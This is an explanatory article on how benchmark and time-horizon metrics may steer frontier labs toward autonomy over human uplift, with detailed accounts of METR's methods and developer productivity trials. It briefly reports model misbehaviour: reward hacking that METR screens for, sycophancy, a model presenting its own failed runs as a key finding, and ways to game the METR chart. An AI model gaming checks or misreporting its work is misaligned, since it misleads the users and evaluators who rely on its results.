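# How headline capability metrics steer what frontier AI labs choose to build

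## What is a headline capability metric, and how does measuring autonomy differ from measuring uplift?

A headline capability metric is the single number that outsiders, and often developers, use to summarise how capable an AI model is. It is usually based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a benchmark serves as a proxy for the situations in which someone might use a model, since nobody can test them all. A score on the image-recognition test ImageNet, for instance, matters more as evidence that a model can recognise things in general than for the particular categories in the test.

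Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their announcements rely heavily on benchmark scores. For example, OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, a flagship model of autumn 2026, gives results of 98%, 99.9% and 100% in its opening lines.

Capability metrics can measure autonomy, which is what an AI system completes with no human help during the task, or uplift, which is how much more, faster or better people work with AI than without it. In an autonomy test, someone sets the task and checks the result after the system has finished. In an uplift study, researchers compare what people get done with and without the AI, using either the same people in both conditions or two separate groups. An uplift study therefore always needs human participants, but an autonomy test can run without any once the tasks and the scoring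 rule exist.

### Who publishes the best-known numbers

Four organisations outside the labs publish most of the numbers that people quote.

The time horizon is probably the most famous autonomy metric. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

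The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, according to its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. A point on this scale has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals about four months of recent progress.

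The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm also tracks cost per task, which can matter more to a buyer than rank. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost.

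A headline score can depend heavily on the test set-up. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test, with the foundation's standard harness (the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions). It scored 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own set-up. OpenAI's announcement led with the higher figure.

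These numbers all score a model working alone. None of them reports what a person achieves with the model's help.

Combining many abilities into one number also hides differences between models that can matter to a programmer or mathematician choosing between them. Epoch AI now attaches probabilities to its rankings, and Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering benchmarks alone, 167 to 164.

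### Automatic grading, and what happens when a score becomes a target

Most benchmarks use automatic grading, in which a program does the scoring without a human judge. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a numerical answer is right, and it can do so thousands of times at little cost. But automatic grading narrows the choice of tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark scores run ahead of AI's economic effects partly because many benchmarks contain only work that is easy to grade.

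Autonomy metrics tend to be graded automatically, but they don't have to be. Artificial Analysis has people rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of real freelance projects, people compare the AI's deliverables with a human professional's. Both still measure autonomy, because people only judge the work after the AI has finished it.

The same sort of checking program can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and training makes the behaviour that led to passes more likely. A task that suits an automatically graded benchmark therefore tends to suit training as well. An uplift study is less convenient for training because every data point takes some of a person's working time. It is unclear how far skills learned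 this way carry over to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists this as an open problem, but says there may not be much loss.

Benchmarks now saturate quickly, meaning that top systems soon score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra, with a score of 98%, saturates the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The time horizon has the same problem. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, and by August Epoch AI was describing the measure as already saturated.

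Scores can also lose their meaning before they reach the ceiling. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A score is informative because systems that score well usually also do the real job well. Once developers work directly on the score, they find ways to raise it without improving how well their systems do the real job. Nguyen gives the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot prioritizes agreeing with its users over telling them the truth. AI researchers use the slang term "benchmaxxing" for the deliberate version, in which a developer puts high benchmark scores first even while its models lag at the abilities those benchmarks are meant to measure.

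The worry that metrics steer research is separate from Goodhart's law, which concerns a score that stops being accurate. Even a perfectly accurate score could steer research. Suppose a benchmark measured autonomous work without any error, and every lab improved its score honestly. The labs might still have put effort into autonomy that could have gone into something more useful to the people who work with their models. Better test design would make a score more accurate but would not address the choice of goal.

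### Two models that the two metrics rank differently

That choice of goal matters only if a more autonomous model can provide less uplift, which an invented example shows is possible. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes without AI. With AI, the person lets the model try first, then spends 10 minutes reviewing the attempt, whether or not it succeeded. Model A succeeds alone 60% of the time, but when it fails, the person must redo the task from scratch. Model B succeeds only 40% of the time, but when it fails, it leaves partial work that the person can finish in 25 minutes.

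The average time per task is the review time plus the chance of failure multiplied by the time it takes to put a failure right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 60% | 40% |
| Time to put a failure right | 60 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Average time per task | 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes | 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25 minutes |
| Speed compared with working by hand | about 1.8 times | 2.4 times |

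Model A scores higher on autonomy, while Model B provides more uplift. Model A would have to succeed 75% of the time to help its user as much as Model B does.

The average time depends on review time, success rate and repair time, but an autonomy metric measures only the success rate. Suppose B's developer can make only one improvement. Raising the success rate from 40% to 50% would lower the average to 22.5 minutes. Making failed attempts easier to finish, so that they take 15 minutes instead of 25, would lower it to 19. The second option helps the user more, but a developer who watches only the autonomy score would choose the first, because the second leaves that score unchanged.

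But if a company runs thousands of these tasks overnight with no person involved and keeps whatever passes an automatic check, A delivers 50% more finished tasks than B. The disagreement also shrinks as models improve, because at success rates close to 100% there is hardly anything left to repair, and both averages approach the 10 minutes of review.

The example optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Hong and colleagues tested leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A tired reviewer might well miss that mistake, and the consequences would appear later, so the example's 10 minutes would not include them.

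Partial success, however, is common in real work. The two best models in that test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task, but they add that the output can still help if a person checks it and fixes the mistakes. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models did not meet the employee standard either. The share of criteria met doesn't measure how long the fixes take, which is what put B ahead in the example.

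Real models may rarely rank in opposite orders like this. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across fields that seem unrelated, so a model that is better at one thing is usually better at most things. If uplift follows the same pattern, the choice between the two kinds of metric would seldom change which model ranks first. But hardly any benchmark has a person working alongside the model, so the correlation provides little evidence about repair time or ease of review. Although the arithmetic shows that the rankings can differ, finding out whether they do requires studies of people at work.

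### The claim in three parts

The worry about headline metrics is that they influence what the labs build, that this influence favours autonomy over uplift, and that the result is hard to reverse. People often argue for these three claims together, but each can be true while the next is false.

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that benchmarks turn performance into an explicit target, and that researchers refine and scale up the methods that raise the score and drop the ones that do not. Nguyen also suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark for that ability exists. This is conjecture, but it is the kind of effect we would expect if benchmarks influence what researchers work on.

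Headline metrics can influence what labs build without favouring autonomy at the expense of uplift. A metric might lead a lab to shift its focus from software to mathematics, which would change only which tasks its models learn to do alone. Pursuing a higher autonomy score can also help users. Each ten-percentage-point gain in model A's success rate saves its user six minutes per task, whatever the developer intended. The claim that headline metrics steer labs towards autonomy over uplift holds only if labs are passing over improvements such as easier review or more usable partial work because these don't raise a prominent metric.

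A tilt towards autonomy also doesn't have to last. Lock-in means that an early choice persists because switching has become costly, even if another choice would now be better. Labs that only follow headline metrics are not locked in, since they could follow a different metric next year, and they keep needing new ones anyway as old ones saturate. Lock-in would require something expensive to replace, such as training tasks, software or staff expertise useful for little besides autonomous agents.

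Labs may instead build agents for reasons unrelated to metrics, for instance because customers will pay more for finished work than for help with it. Labs could then be committed to autonomy, even permanently, and publishing a better uplift metric would not change much about what they build.

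## How is the time horizon computed, and what does it leave out?

If headline numbers influence what labs build, then what raises METR's time horizon matters. A lab that wanted its models to have a longer horizon would have to improve them on particular kinds of task, and it could neglect other things its users care about without shortening the horizon.

### From tasks to pass rates

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 SWAA tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. The 97 HCAST tasks take from one minute to 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes eight hours. The seven RE-Bench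 tasks are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

METR bases each task's length on how long it takes a human. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. For the original paper, they made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR then takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts' times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

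The AI then attempts the same tasks. METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, then runs it six times on each task in the main set (the original paper used about eight runs). A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass threshold at roughly human performance. A run that does nine tenths of the job therefore counts the same as a run that does nothing. In the earlier example, model B was more useful because of this kind of partial work.

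METR also looks for cheating, usually called reward hacking, in which a model passes the automatic check without doing the task properly. It uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

Every run has a limit on time and on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks that the model had enough tokens, but the result still describes a model with a particular harness and a particular allowance of computing power. The harness can affect the result. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3 (OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025), scored significantly worse with the new software, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. The horizon also doesn't measure what a success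 costs or how long the AI takes. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for five hours.

### The formula and a worked example

Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

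Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the length of the task in human time. For each model, the fit chooses the values of h and β that make the model's record of passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

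Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The model should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks, 65% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, note that an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1:

0.6 × (log₂ 240 − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

The bracket must equal 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 240 minutes, which is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

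Kwa and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's model with base 2, as above. With natural logarithms, a β of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 24 minutes. The choice of base doesn't affect h or the fitted curve, but it changes β, so anyone who reuses a published β has to know the base.

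The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate test of reliability. The ratio between them depends only on β. In the example, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six for real models. METR (2026) tried about a dozen alternative curves and found that a version with one β for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. In that version, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds nothing to a comparison between models.

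The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When deciding what to delegate, a user who can learn which tasks it reliably completes and which it reliably fails gets much more out of the model than one who can't, and the horizon doesn't measure how easy this is to learn.

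The method cannot yet measure time horizons at higher reliability levels. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The whole suite had 170 tasks at the time. METR added that some work needs success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating.

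### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

The first estimates ran from two seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to well over an hour for the best models of spring 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although people had actually completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. The new suite changed the estimates for individual models, and not all in the same direction:

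| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was now 131 days, a little over four months. The original figure of seven months also covered earlier years, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress nearly doubled in speed, as people often suggest. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was already 165 days, so about half of the difference comes from leaving out the years before 2023 and the other half from the new tasks. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. These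 numbers are good evidence of acceleration, but the amount depends on the starting date.

Models soon became too capable for the new suite, too. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart in February 2026 and, after correcting its calculation in early March, put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this was much too conservative. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans would need for many of them are guesses. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

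METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. It tested public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research, using a new suite that includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a human work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier estimates. Going from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or between ten and eleven months at that rate, and about that much time passed between the two models.

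### The tests of judgment

The November update also includes more open-ended work, where a program can't determine whether an answer is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

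Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. But these ratings have no unit comparable to hours, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The results on checkable tasks are therefore still the part of the update that people can easily plot and repeat, even though METR deliberately sought out less checkable tasks as well.

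People disagree about how much of this gap carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

### How far the numbers could be off

A few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from the time of Claude Opus 4.5's release, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a score. It also suggested that because METR publishes the topics of its tasks, a lab could exploit this by fine-tuning on many prompts about cybersecurity and about training machine learning models.

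A few tasks can add hours to a model's time horizon, even without any apparent gaming. About 15% of the version 1.1 tasks are public. When METR removed these, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five RE-Bench tasks accounted for nearly all of that drop. One of them involves training a small language model to chat, and Opus 4.6 always succeeded at it, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems in general.

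The shape of the curve can also lower a model's score when its results improve. METR took Opus 4.6's results, changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A few failures on trivial tasks make the logistic curve shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. So making a model more reliable on short tasks, which users would surely notice, could lower its best-known score. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had also made the curves too shallow, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

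The most hostile critique, Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news site Transformer, concerns METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. Witkin objects that METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional network, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin adds that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. He argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart and that METR should abandon it.

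METR acknowledges much of this. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. METR's rough correction would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

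Witkin's critique doesn't establish that the trend is wrong too. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the real trend flatter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals for individual models became 14% wider. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed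 by less than 10% in every version.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. This is close to Witkin's point, and METR raises a related concern in its January note. Most long tasks have no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. On present evidence, it seems right to trust the long-run trend much more than any single model's value, and to be wary of the most recent part of the trend. Witkin is right that the individual values are imprecise. METR agrees in its note, and says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

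Even if the time horizon were measured perfectly, multiplying it by the same factor would not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this two-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it, so some of the rapid growth between 2023 and early 2025 may have required less improvement than it seems to. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, in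 the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. A claim that capability itself grows exponentially therefore goes beyond what a chart of any such measure can support.

### What kind of work counts

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. This is fair to the AI and the human testers, since neither knows the project. But people usually work on projects they already know. When METR tried the method on issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The AI succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

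This difference has a large effect on uplift. A task labelled as five hours might take someone who knows the code between 17 minutes and an hour. That person is also most likely to be using the AI, and reviewing its attempt could take up much of the time saved. A longer horizon on METR's tasks might matter a lot to a company that would otherwise hire a contractor, but much less to an experienced maintainer.

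Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works or whether some resource is limited. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the main result because these tasks are closer to real jobs. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and success rates were rising at a similar pace on both halves. METR has also found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

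Time horizons vary even more by field of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. In its January note, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

All of this favours work that labs can easily train on, because they can use the same automatic checks in training. The January note argues that to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate real-world ability, METR would more or less have to make more realistic training tasks than the labs do, which is hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's tasks were all automatically scorable, which is where reinforcement learning works best. This would make horizons grow quickly even if every lab ignored METR's chart.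 A fast-rising horizon is therefore poor evidence that the chart influences what labs build, because the metric and the training method both rely on automatically checkable tasks.

None of the tasks behind METR's January note involves interacting with a person. METR explains in the note that converting a time horizon into a research speedup would require knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves when they use a given model on a task of a given length. It suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or coding tool logs. The conversion is unlikely to be simple, because a model with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but METR expects that it would fail in more complicated ways and need more human work each time. If helping it took twice as long each time, the person would save no time.

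## What do studies of human productivity with AI find, and why are they hard to run?

Researchers can also measure uplift directly, as METR did in a trial in early 2025.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any tool or none, and they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246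 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without any more work getting done, because it writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues instead timed tasks that the developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on a simple average, but they happened to be slightly harder. After using the predictions to correct for this, the study found that they took 19% longer.

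The trial's main result was that AI increased the time developers took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

To see where the time went, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. When AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues consider these explanations speculative, because a trial of this size can't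 reliably compare subgroups, but they fit the invented example of models A and B, where time spent on review and repair determined which model helped more. Preliminary evidence also suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of such tasks right while leaving out documentation or tests. A model can apparently do much of a task by itself and still slow down an expert who has to finish it.

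The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of spring 2025, among 16 developers working on projects where AI was at a disadvantage. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that small new projects, or code that a developer doesn't know, might give the opposite result. The more lasting finding is probably the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and their measured speed, because much of the later evidence on uplift relies on self-reports.

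### The second trial, and who stayed out of it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
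| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so even at face value the results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR advised against taking them at face value because too many people and tasks were missing.

By then many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks from the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI.

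Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 75% on the other four. The overall saving would be 33%, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

Not every problem pushes the estimate the same way:

| Problem | How it distorts the comparison | Measured speedup |
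|---|---|---|
| Developers refused to work without AI | The people who expect to gain most are missing | Too low |
| Developers withheld tasks | The tasks on which AI should help most are missing | Too low |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | More people and tasks drop out, because the money no longer makes up for losing AI | Too low |
| Some tasks assigned to the no-AI condition were never finished | If developers gave up on the longest ones, working by hand looks faster than it is | Probably too low |
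| Developers did other work while agents ran | They struggled to say how long each task had taken | Too low if they counted the waiting, too high if they left out supervision |
| Quality differed between conditions | Extra tests and documentation take time, while careless code saves it | Could go either way |

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called the data only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR also thought the missing people and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias, although the heaviest users of AI are probably among them.

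TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how large the bias could be. TFD found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the top of the observed range, and got a speedup of about 20%. These assumptions favour a large speedup, and TFD doesn't present the result as a best guess. The true speedup could still be higher than 20%, because the missing developers could lie well outside the observed range.

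### Speed and value

Some developers told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks that suited AI. METR (2026) explained in a May note that this makes the question "how much faster?" ambiguous. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day.

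The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%. The three figures differ more as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% for value.

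This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task and choose their work accordingly. The first trial gives reason to doubt this. METR's staff also use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. A polished dashboard that would have taken a week by hand counts as a week saved, even if nobody needed it.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how AI affected the speed of their work and, in three ways, its value, for instance by asking how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answer was 3x for speed, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and forecast 2.5x for March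 2027.

There is reason to doubt the survey's March 2025 figure of 1.3x. At about that time, the developers in the first trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but it was actually slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so 1.3x could be right for them, but it is much closer to what the trial's developers believed than to what METR measured. METR is also cautious about the survey because only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know that the trial's developers misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see the resulting work, it was confident that they were overstating the gain.

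Transcripts of people's sessions with AI avoid some of these memory problems. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts would have taken without AI. Seven METR staff had produced the transcripts in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x per person. METR treats these as soft upper bounds, partly because people use the agent where they expect it to help, and partly because of "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. In a sample of one person's work, these tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

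The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Both METR trials timed individual tasks, so they may have missed much of the gain from running several agents at once. But the extra tasks people give to parallel agents may be the ones least worth doing.

### More code, somewhat more software

Two large studies from 2026 tracked developers' output over months instead of relying on self-reports. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the codebase) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to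 April 2026.

Nobody randomised who used AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This difference-in-differences design gives the right answer if, without AI, both groups would have followed the same trend.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After removing changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more, so a trial of a few weeks would mostly capture the initial jump. The size of the effect is less certain than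 its direction. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

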